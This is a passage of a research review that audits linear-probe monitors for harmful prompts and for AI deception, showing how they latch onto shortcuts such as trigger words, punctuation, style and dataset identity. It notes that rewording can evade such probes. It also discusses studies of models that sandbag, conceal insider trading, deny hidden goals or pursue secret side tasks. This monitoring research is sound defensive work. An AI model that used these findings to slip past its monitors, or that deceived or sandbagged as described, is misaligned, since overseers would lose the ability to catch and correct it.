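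They then tested probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and on one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The new prompts came from HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, and from Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table covers two of the seven models, and its last three columns give the share of prompts that the probe flagged.

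| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, same sources | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |

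Across the seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. A threshold that was too strict for the new prompts cannot fully explain these low rates, because the probes also raised false alarms on Dolly. The last probe in the table ranked a tenth of the harmless Dolly prompts above every harmful HarmBench prompt.

The drop may be due to sentence type. Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could learn to flag questions, and would then miss the harmful instructions in AdvBench and flag harmless questions in Dolly. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a probe that had learned to detect only some types of harm, so the drop alone doesn't establish the cause.

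Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which combine evidence from separate word counts, on single words and on runs of two or three words. The classifiers' accuracy on sources included in the training data ranged from 84% to 100%, and was mostly above 95%. This surface-only baseline shows that the datasets contain shortcuts, but not that the probes rely on them.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, 2026) made a similar comparison on 15 models and extended it to reworded prompts. On the reworded prompts, trained probes did better than a classifier based on word counts, but only about as well as one using general-purpose sentence embeddings. Activations may therefore add little to what sentence embeddings already capture, although two classifiers with similar scores can still rely on different cues.

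### The same form with harmless content

To test directly whether detectors rely on shallow cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length. The cleaned prompts are benign, so a good detector should let them through. For the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original test set to 20.6% on the cleaned prompts, which means it wrongly flagged 79.4% of them.

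Wang and colleagues say in one caption that the probes keep high accuracy on cleaned prompts, which contradicts their numbers. The mistake matters because scoring the cleaned prompts as harmful would reverse the conclusion, since an accuracy of 20.6% would then mean that the probe had correctly stopped flagging most of them. Their discussion of the next experiment makes clear that the correct label for these prompts is "benign".

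In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their phrasing and sentence structure but not their harmless meaning. The same probe's accuracy rose to 96.0%, so it now flagged only 4.0% of the paraphrased prompts. A complete test would cover all four combinations of content and form, but the study covers only three.

| Share flagged by the Llama-3.1-8B probe | Original form | New form |
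|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | About 99% | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% | 4.0% |

Removing the harm lowered the share of prompts flagged by about 20 percentage points, and then changing the form lowered it by another 75, which is good evidence that the probe relies on form. Testing the missing combination, harmful requests in a different form, would show whether the probe also responds to harm. If it still flagged most of these requests, its main fault would be false alarms. If it flagged few, attackers could evade it by rewording their requests.

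Three details of the procedure may have exaggerated the effect:

- The cleaned test sets probably included versions of prompts from the training data. One source, MaliciousInstruct, has only 100 prompts, and scores such as 11% and 17% are impossible on a single test of the 20 that a 20% split would leave. A probe may flag a near-copy of a harmful prompt that it has already seen.
- GPT-4o had instructions to choose harmless words that look or sound like the harmful ones, and one of its examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Strange wording could itself raise a probe's score.
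- The paraphrases have GPT-4o's style, which may resemble Alpaca's prompts, since an earlier OpenAI model wrote those.

An auditor could avoid the first problem by cleaning only held-out prompts. To address the others, the auditor could make equally odd substitutions in Alpaca prompts and have GPT-4o rewrite the cleaned prompts without changing their form.

A more flexible classifier did not solve the problem. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a small neural network all scored about 23–30% on cleaned prompts. When Wang and colleagues used three of the language models directly, prompting them to classify each prompt as malicious or not, the models classified 96.5–100% of prompts correctly in four datasets. Those were the original datasets, where trigger words also help, so the result does not show that the models would classify the cleaned prompts correctly.

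The last step used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40–80% of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words. This result is weaker evidence than the word swap, because XSTest prompts may differ from the harmless training prompts in other ways. Changing only "kill" to "stop" in the same prompt would isolate the word's effect.

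### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin started with the data instead of the wording. The benchmark has 105,034 prompts from 18 datasets. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both the training and test prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a detector on all datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds.

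The fall in AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912 described earlier was for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Across four models, the gap between the two kinds of test ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

A detector could do well on this benchmark just by recognising which dataset each prompt came from. Given the dataset sizes and malicious shares that Fomin lists, a detector that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset would have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.97. The datasets are also easy to recognise. A classifier trained on SAE features identified the right one 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

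The overall gap hides large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| enron (all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although the two datasets have similar content. On InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, it caught 98.9%, while a probe on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none.

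Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because a held-out dataset may also contain a new kind of attack. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, leaving the probe no dataset of direct harmful requests to learn from, the detection rate on the two datasets fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

Differences in score scale may also contribute. Each held-out dataset is scored by a different classifier, so the pooled AUROC compares malicious prompts scored by one classifier with benign prompts scored by another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for a third. Fomin had to pool the scores because AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against a shared set of benign ones, which gives every malicious dataset its own AUROC.

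### Coefficient retention

To find features that depend on a single dataset, Fomin compared the weights of classifiers trained with and without each one. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min over i of [w_j(−i) / w_j],

where w_j is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on every dataset and w_j(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. A value near 1 means that no single dataset matters much to the weight. A negative ratio means that the weight changed sign, and Fomin counts it as 0.

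| | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Feature 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In this invented example, most of feature 1's weight comes from dataset C. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights qualified. The count depends on the cut-off, since 7 features were below 0.3 and 28 were below 0.7. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the top 50 were below 0.5.

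Eight of the 14 features were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so they looked like useful signs of an attack. But one of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was excluded.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is shallow. Six of the flagged features depended on mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. Every mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt, which is an obvious shortcut. But mosscap is also the benchmark's main source of password attacks, so a feature that responds to requests for secrets would also lose weight when mosscap is removed. A shallow feature that responds to a trigger word found in many attack datasets would keep its weight and count as stable. The auditor still has to read what activates each feature.

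### Why the ablation curve was flat

Fomin then set all 14 features to zero. On held-out data, the average AUROC for the six datasets that contain both classes fell from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the missing ones, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

With so many other features, the classifier could plausibly make up for the loss of these 14, especially if Fomin retrained it after the ablation, which the paper does not specify. But the 14 features may also have contributed little on these datasets to begin with.

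A shortcut widens the gap mainly by raising the score on familiar datasets. On a held-out dataset the same cue is often uninformative, so removing it changes the score little, even if shortcuts cause much of the gap. Fomin reports the ablation only for held-out datasets. Repeating it in ordinary cross-validation would show how much the 14 features had raised the score on familiar datasets.

A simple model shows how a flat curve and a large gap can occur together. In the same setup as for detectors A and B, suppose a detector has one intended cue with m = 1 and 60 independent style cues with m = 0.3. All 61 cues help on familiar datasets, but on a new dataset the style cues average zero in both classes, so they only add noise.

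| Style cues removed | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 65.4% | 34.1 points |
| 14 | 98.8% | 67.0% | 31.8 points |
| 30 | 97.3% | 69.8% | 27.4 points |
| 60 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 points |

The style cues cause the entire gap, but removing 14 of them barely changes either accuracy. Retraining would make no difference here because the cues are independent.

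### Removing dataset identity

A broader ablation targets everything that identifies the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to name a prompt's dataset from the activations, extracted the 16 main directions from its weights, and projected them out. The detector's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.02 for ten random sets of 16 directions. The effect ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on llmail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

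These two datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the share that the detector flags at a fixed threshold. A general shift in the detector's scores could change that share greatly without changing how well it ranks prompts. The random control is also weak because, unlike Jiang's, it was not matched for variance. Directions that separate datasets probably account for much more of the variance than random ones do.

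Fomin interprets the loss as a sign that the directions for dataset identity and for malicious content overlap. The 16 directions contain 9.2% of the squared length of the detector's direction, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Some overlap is unavoidable in this benchmark because some datasets contain only malicious prompts and others only benign ones. If an edit gave all datasets the same average activations, no linear probe could separate these two groups better than a constant prediction. This is an extreme case of the conflict He and colleagues described between erasing a shortcut and keeping information about the label.

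The projection was one of seven attempts to improve performance on held-out datasets. Fomin tested six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Repair | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Projecting out 16 dataset directions | −1.75 points |
| Weighting each prompt by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 points |
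| Weighting each prompt by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 points |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 points, depending on the method |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

Reweighting fails because it changes how much each prompt counts but cannot supply a benign prompt in the style of a malicious-only dataset. More data would not help in the "How to" dataset for the same reason. Methods that remove information about which dataset a prompt came from tend to remove some information about its label too, and zeroing 22 features leaves many others that identify the dataset. New examples, such as harmless emails in the format of llmail or harmful requests in the format of a benign dataset, could address the problem more directly.

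David and Fomin had more success when they added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the language model to classify the prompt, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC on held-out datasets by 3.8 points when the classes were called "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 when they were called "A" and "B". The gain was similar on a Gemma model but at most about a point on a Qwen model, whose probe already had an AUROC close to the maximum. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

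### A signal concentrated in ten dimensions

Fomin's ablation suggests a signal spread over many features, but Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, found a signal that seemed concentrated in about 1% of the activation dimensions. The detector in that study needs no harmful examples. It finds the direction along which the last-token activations of 200 Alpaca prompts vary most, then flags any prompt whose activations make an unusual angle with it. On six small Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.94–0.96 for AdvBench against Alpaca and 1.000 for AdvBench against XSTest.

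For the dimension test, Llorente-Saguer used a version of the detector with two reference directions and kept only the dimensions along which the Alpaca prompts varied most. AUROC was highest with ten dimensions, out of 896 or 1,024, and fell as more were added. The test resembles an insertion curve because it kept the top dimensions instead of removing them. The result shows that ten dimensions are enough for this detector, but the others may also contain a signal. Unhelpful dimensions also easily weaken a detector based on angles, because it cannot learn to give them less weight.

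The concentrated signal could well be a shortcut. The angles of AdvBench prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03–0.05 radians, compared with 0.18–0.27 for Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer suspects that AdvBench's narrow sentence template makes its prompts' last-token activations nearly identical.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), a follow-up study, identifies an even simpler cue. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so final punctuation alone nearly separates the two datasets. The follow-up removes punctuation from the end of each prompt. The original study doesn't mention doing this, and its detector read the last token, which in AdvBench would have been the full stop.

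Probes still worked without the punctuation. With 100 labelled examples per class, their average AUROC across 12 models was 0.982 on a test set that included HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest, none of which they had trained on. On four of the models, projecting out the difference between the class means and fitting a new direction gave an average AUROC of only 0.598. This low score is not evidence that the cues are few or shallow, because removing that difference leaves a new linear probe little to use however many cues the data contain.

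*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested what a single direction of this kind responds to. Schwarz fitted an adapted version of the follow-up's probe to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, again without final punctuation, on five models, and applied it to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack.

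| Range across five models | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, matched requests | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful matched requests flagged | 94–100% |
| Legitimate matched requests flagged | 69–99% |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% |

The direction carries some information about harm, because the harmful request usually scored higher than its partner. It also responds strongly to something the two requests share, probably the topic, so no single threshold worked well. XSTest did not reveal this problem, because the probes rarely flagged its prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes, trained on other combinations of datasets, flagged 40–80% of those prompts. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a detector can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

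Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it, so their activations contained the information needed to draw that distinction. Text-only classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca also did worse on the matched pairs, which suggests that the training data caused at least part of the problem.

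## Worked audit of deception detectors

A deception detector has to do more than recognise a kind of text, because the same sentence can be a lie in one setting and honest in another. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained linear probes for this task on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used two training sets:

- Instructed pairs combine the opening of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one.
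- Role-play examples contain the model's answers in simple scenarios that give it a reason to lie. In one, an athlete with a twisted ankle wants the coach's permission to play.

In the instructed pairs, the response is the same in both classes, and the researchers leave out its last five tokens, so the statement ends before it becomes true or false. Only the instruction differs between the classes, so only the instruction can reveal the label. The role-play answers do differ, so their wording could reveal the label, and they all occur within fiction.

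The tests used more realistic behaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and may conceal it. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still thought this performance was not good enough for a robust defence. Ordinary chat is also a lenient test for false alarms because it seldom contains role-play, open falsehoods or talk about lying. A probe that detected any of these instead of deception could still pass.

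### False statements without deceit

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues ran a harder test for *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for human-like misalignment in AI (not the *Position* paper on training dynamics mentioned earlier). They applied both probes to responses that resemble deception but deceive nobody, so every flag is a false alarm. For example, the model played a game of "wrong answers only" or, playing an actor in rehearsal, recited a student's made-up excuse.

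| Response | Flagged by instructed-pairs probe | Flagged by role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Under 36% | Under 36% |

Like the word swap that Wang and colleagues used on malicious prompts, this test removes the intended property and keeps the cues. It shows that the probes respond to something other than deceit, but a single cue does not easily explain the pattern. False content is not enough to trigger the instructed-pairs probe, which passed nearly all the peasant's answers, including claims that the human eye can see evil spirits. Mentions of lying in the prompt are not enough either. The probes flagged few translations, although the translation prompt describes a worker who wants to fake an illness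 and contains the word "deception".

Recital and paraphrase both start from a lie in the role-play data, but only recital repeats it word for word. In the published example, the paraphrase comes with comments about the rewording, which could dilute the signal because each probe's score is an average over all the tokens in a response. The alien's rate may be low simply because there was little falsehood to detect. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

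The test has limits. The instructed-pairs probe was trained on unfinished statements, but here it scored whole responses. Gupta and colleagues also report only false-positive rates, so the probes might still rank real lies above sarcasm, just as Schwarz's probes usually ranked a harmful request above its legitimate partner. The role-play training set counts a fictional character's lie as deception, so a probe that flags an actor reciting such a lie is doing something close to what it was trained to do.

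### An ablation curve with up to 100 rounds

Stress tests can expose a cue but can't show how many there are. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) present the plainest ablation curve for deception in *Caught in the Act*. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write short arguments for right or wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They counted arguments for wrong answers as deceptive. Linear probes on the last token's activations were near chance for the smallest models and reached about 90% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek.

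Boxo and colleagues then ran INLP. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but took nearly 100 rounds to do so for the DeepSeek model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They conclude that the larger models encode deception along many directions, and they present the test as a check that the probes had not merely learned correlated features.

The curve supports neither conclusion. Rescaling the activations or changing the probes' penalty can change the number of rounds without changing the information. The number also depends on the signal's initial strength. Suppose that accuracy is Φ(√S), as for detectors A and B, and that each round removes a tenth of S. A probe that starts at 90% then needs 62 rounds to come within two points of chance, while one that starts at 70% needs 45. This 17-round gap is smaller than the one in the experiment, so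 starting accuracy is probably only part of the explanation.

A large number of directions would not rule out correlated features either. Verma's fake-news classifier, for example, got many cues from house style, all of them shallow.

Boxo and colleagues report no random control. Removing 100 random directions would probably reduce a refitted probe's performance only slightly, because these models have thousands of activations per token, but nobody can confirm this without the control. Running INLP on a second label would be an even more useful control. The questions come from subjects such as nutrition and international law, so an auditor could erase the subject instead of deception. If that also took far more rounds in the larger models, the difference would reflect the models' size or the way they scale their activations, and would not be specific to deception.

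Both kinds of argument came from the same prompt, which allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy, so no instruction to lie reveals the label, as one can in the instructed pairs. But defending an assigned answer is closer to a debating exercise than to a lie. The probe may only detect that the argument contradicts what the model has learned, which would explain why it failed on the smallest models, which have learned fewer of the answers. It could also detect strained writing, because the models followed their instructions less well when they argued for a wrong answer, although a filter was meant to remove arguments with such faults. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that assigned arguments may not capture true deception.

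In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also interpret INLP results as a sign that deception is partly distributed. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. On the test where the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, INLP lowered the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.74 in an early layer and from 0.84 to 0.82 in a later one. But in most of the other tests, the ordinary probe scored near or below chance, so INLP had little useful signal to remove.

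### New styles

A probe can also fail because its training examples are too uniform. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new data of the same kind. Kumar then rewrote the text in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and poetry, and trained new probes on the original data plus four of these styles.

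| Average AUROC | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Eight new styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Four unseen styles, after training on the other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The original probe for the largest model did no better than guessing on the new styles, although the model's activations contained enough information for a near-perfect score. The first two rows describe a frozen probe and the last describes a new one, so they measure different things, as frozen and refit curves do. The averages also cover different sets of styles, but the gain of 0.498 is too large for that to explain much of it.

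Kumar also limited probes to the top principal components of the activations. With one component, the AUROC was 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model, while five or more recovered most of the signal. Kumar takes this as evidence that deception does not lie along a single direction.

That does not follow, because a linear probe on five components still has a single direction, as detector B did with its ten cues. The test shows that the direction of greatest variance is not the one that best separates the classes. Kumar's finding that probes transfer poorly between datasets is better evidence against one universal direction for deception.

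Another test ablates a named cue, the model's uncertainty about its next word. A model may be less certain when it lies, so a probe could be measuring uncertainty instead of deception. Kumar removed the part of the signal that uncertainty could predict, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004, which is good evidence that the probes did not need that cue.

The instruction remains a more serious possible shortcut. System prompts told the models to be honest or to lie in every style, so training on varied styles can't remove it. In the factual questions, Kumar found that 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive might not be, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. If 29% of those responses were correct and a probe could recognise only false answers, it would have to guess on the correct ones, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.86. A score of 0.998 therefore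 suggests that the probe detects the instruction, or the model's attempt to follow it, whether or not the answer is false.

### Choosing which components to keep

An auditor can try to remove the parts of the activations that carry shortcuts instead of adding training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the datasets of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained probes only on role-play, using 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses, and tested them on sandbagging and on two parts of the insider-trading scenario. In the first part, the trader reports on a trade. In the second, the trader has already hidden the use of inside information and has to confirm that it used none.

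The probe's AUROC was 0.874 for the confirmations, 0.706 for the reports and 0.606 for sandbagging. To see whether a better probe was possible, the researchers projected the activations onto 100 principal components of the role-play data. They then built a subset by repeatedly adding the component that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed nearly as well on held-out target examples as one trained on the target itself.

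This search needs labels that an auditor usually won't have, so Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components from their descriptions. They gave a language model the eight role-play examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They told it to give surface cues low ratings. No component received a rating above 6, and 19 received a 6 twice.

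| AUROC of a probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the reports, the descriptions closed 78% of the gap to the search with target labels, but for sandbagging they closed only 25%. The method resembles SHIFT, except that a language model makes the choice instead of a person.

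A probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as well as the original. Ablating components in order of weight would remove these first and correctly show that the probe relies on them, but the shape of the resulting curve would not show that they fail on other kinds of deception. Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target was also unreliable, since it worked for the reports but gave a below-chance result for sandbagging.

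As a control, Yoo and Skapars removed the 19 chosen components and trained a probe on the other 81. It did worse than the probe on the chosen 19 for all three targets, including the confirmations, where every other method did about equally well. The probe on the chosen 19 also beat a probe on the 19 components with the most variance, by a wide margin on the reports and sandbagging. So the gain did not come simply from discarding most of the components. However, a probe on 81 components can overfit 231 examples more easily than a probe on 19, and the controls do not include random sets of 19, which would show how much of the gain depends on the descriptions.

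It is also unclear whether the components that transfer belong to one shared representation of deception. When the search was repeated on all the labelled examples, it selected 13 components for the reports, 7 for the confirmations and 15 for sandbagging. Five components appear in two of these sets and none in all three. Random sets of the same sizes would share about four on average. The report and confirmation sets share none, although both come from the insider-trading scenario.

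The descriptions suggest why the gain on sandbagging was so small. Two of the chosen components contrast denial or deflection with specific detail, and another responds to hedging and defensive wording. These cues should help when lying means denying something, but a model that sandbags only has to give wrong answers. Although the cues are less superficial than the word "No", an innocent trader would also deny wrongdoing.

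### Scores below chance

Probes that transfer badly sometimes rank examples backwards. In one of Moustafa and colleagues' tests, the model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Their ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.14 in an early layer and 0.13 in a later one. New probes trained on half of that dataset, using activations from after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 and 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a plain fabrication.

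*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a reversed score can have another cause. In a simple game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite.

| Secret bit | Correct reply to an ally | Correct reply to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose someone trains a "truth probe" on conversations with allies, where the secret bit and the expected reply are always identical. The probe could be tracking either one. If it tracks the reply, it will rank every conversation with a rival the wrong way round. The "How to" detector would also rank prompts the wrong way round if every benign prompt in the test began with "How to" and no harmful one did.

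In a Gemma model trained to play the game, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both scored 1.000. The secret bit was still readable, so the first probe's reversed score did not mean the model had lost or hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but more conversations with allies could not have settled the ambiguity, because the labels are identical in those conversations. The prompt states the bit, and the probe may be detecting a retained copy of it, so the result does not show that models keep track of facts they have to infer.

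Jayabahu gave an instructed Llama model 14 variants of the system prompt and trained a new ally probe for each. The new probes' AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. For the variant where the new probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out allies. A drop after refitting can therefore mean that the new probe learned a different rule, even though no information was lost. An auditor who sees such a drop should also score the old probe on the same examples, where the ablation allows it.

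### Matching the probe to the lie

Some of the poor transfer may come from expecting one probe to detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) kept the design of the instructed pairs but varied the instructions. They wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies, and pairs that worded the contrast between honesty and dishonesty in other ways.

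They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of settings. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction explained 71.0%.

| Probe on Gemma-2-9B | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single instruction on validation data | 0.721 |
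| Best type of deception for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the best probe was chosen using the same data on which its performance is reported. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% if the ranking were random, so the differences between probes are largely real. They also generated a test set for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

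The researchers argue that the probes capture the intent to deceive. Several results support a weaker version of this claim. Both classes used the same responses, with the last five tokens left out, so the probes could not learn from what the model said. When the researchers compared scores, probes trained on seven control instructions, including jokes and role-play, formed a separate group, so the deception probes were not just detecting an unusual instruction.

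But the importance of the instruction is not evidence that the probe detects intent. The instruction is the only thing that separates the classes in training, so it was bound to matter more than the facts. A probe that detected some quality of the instruction's wording would show the same pattern. The original probe also flagged harmless fiction, and in one example it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe trained on outright lies classified that answer correctly. Running the stress tests on all 16 probes would show whether a matched instruction also reduces false alarms on sarcasm and recital.

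### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a probe can go beyond surface cues. They set aside intent and aim to detect statements that the model believes are false. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The evidence that a statement is false usually appears earlier in the same transcript.

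Many of the examples add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a fixed reply. All four combinations occur:

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | True | False |
| Deceptive | False | True |

With equal numbers in each cell, neither the reply nor the honesty of the earlier answer would predict the label alone, so a probe would have to combine the two. This design fills the cells that were empty in the "How to" dataset. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages. Where models had written their own lies, the researchers added examples written by other models so that a probe could not use authorship as a shortcut.

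The four kinds of probe ranged from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. One test used AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents have a secret side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. Performance was still improving when the probes had been trained on all the available data.

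The agents with a side task were instructed to pursue it, so a probe that detects only the instruction could score well here too. But these agents' steps count as negative until the agents start on the side task, and such a probe would flag those steps as well. Reporting an AUROC for these agents alone would make this control stricter, since every step would then come from an agent with the same kind of instruction.

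Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that should not be detectable from the transcript alone. They used eight model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Each pursues a hidden goal and denies it when asked. In one comparison, two organisms deny the same goal, but only one has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

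A cue in the text, whether a word, a style, a role-play setting or an instruction to lie, can't easily explain that result. But the activations come from two different models, so a constant difference between the models' scores might separate them. A second test rules this out by comparing each organism's denials of its own goal with the same organism's denials of goals it does not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the last organism may not believe it has the goal in that setting. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, its AUROC rose to 0.93, but the transcript then also contained evidence of the lie.

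Two other tests rule out fewer shallow cues. In one, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. The false answers are worded differently from the truthful ones, so a probe could score well by recognising an official tone. In the other, a hint led a model to change its answer to an exam question. The researchers first confirmed that the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten without the hint. A reader who knows the subject could still often guess which answer the model believed.

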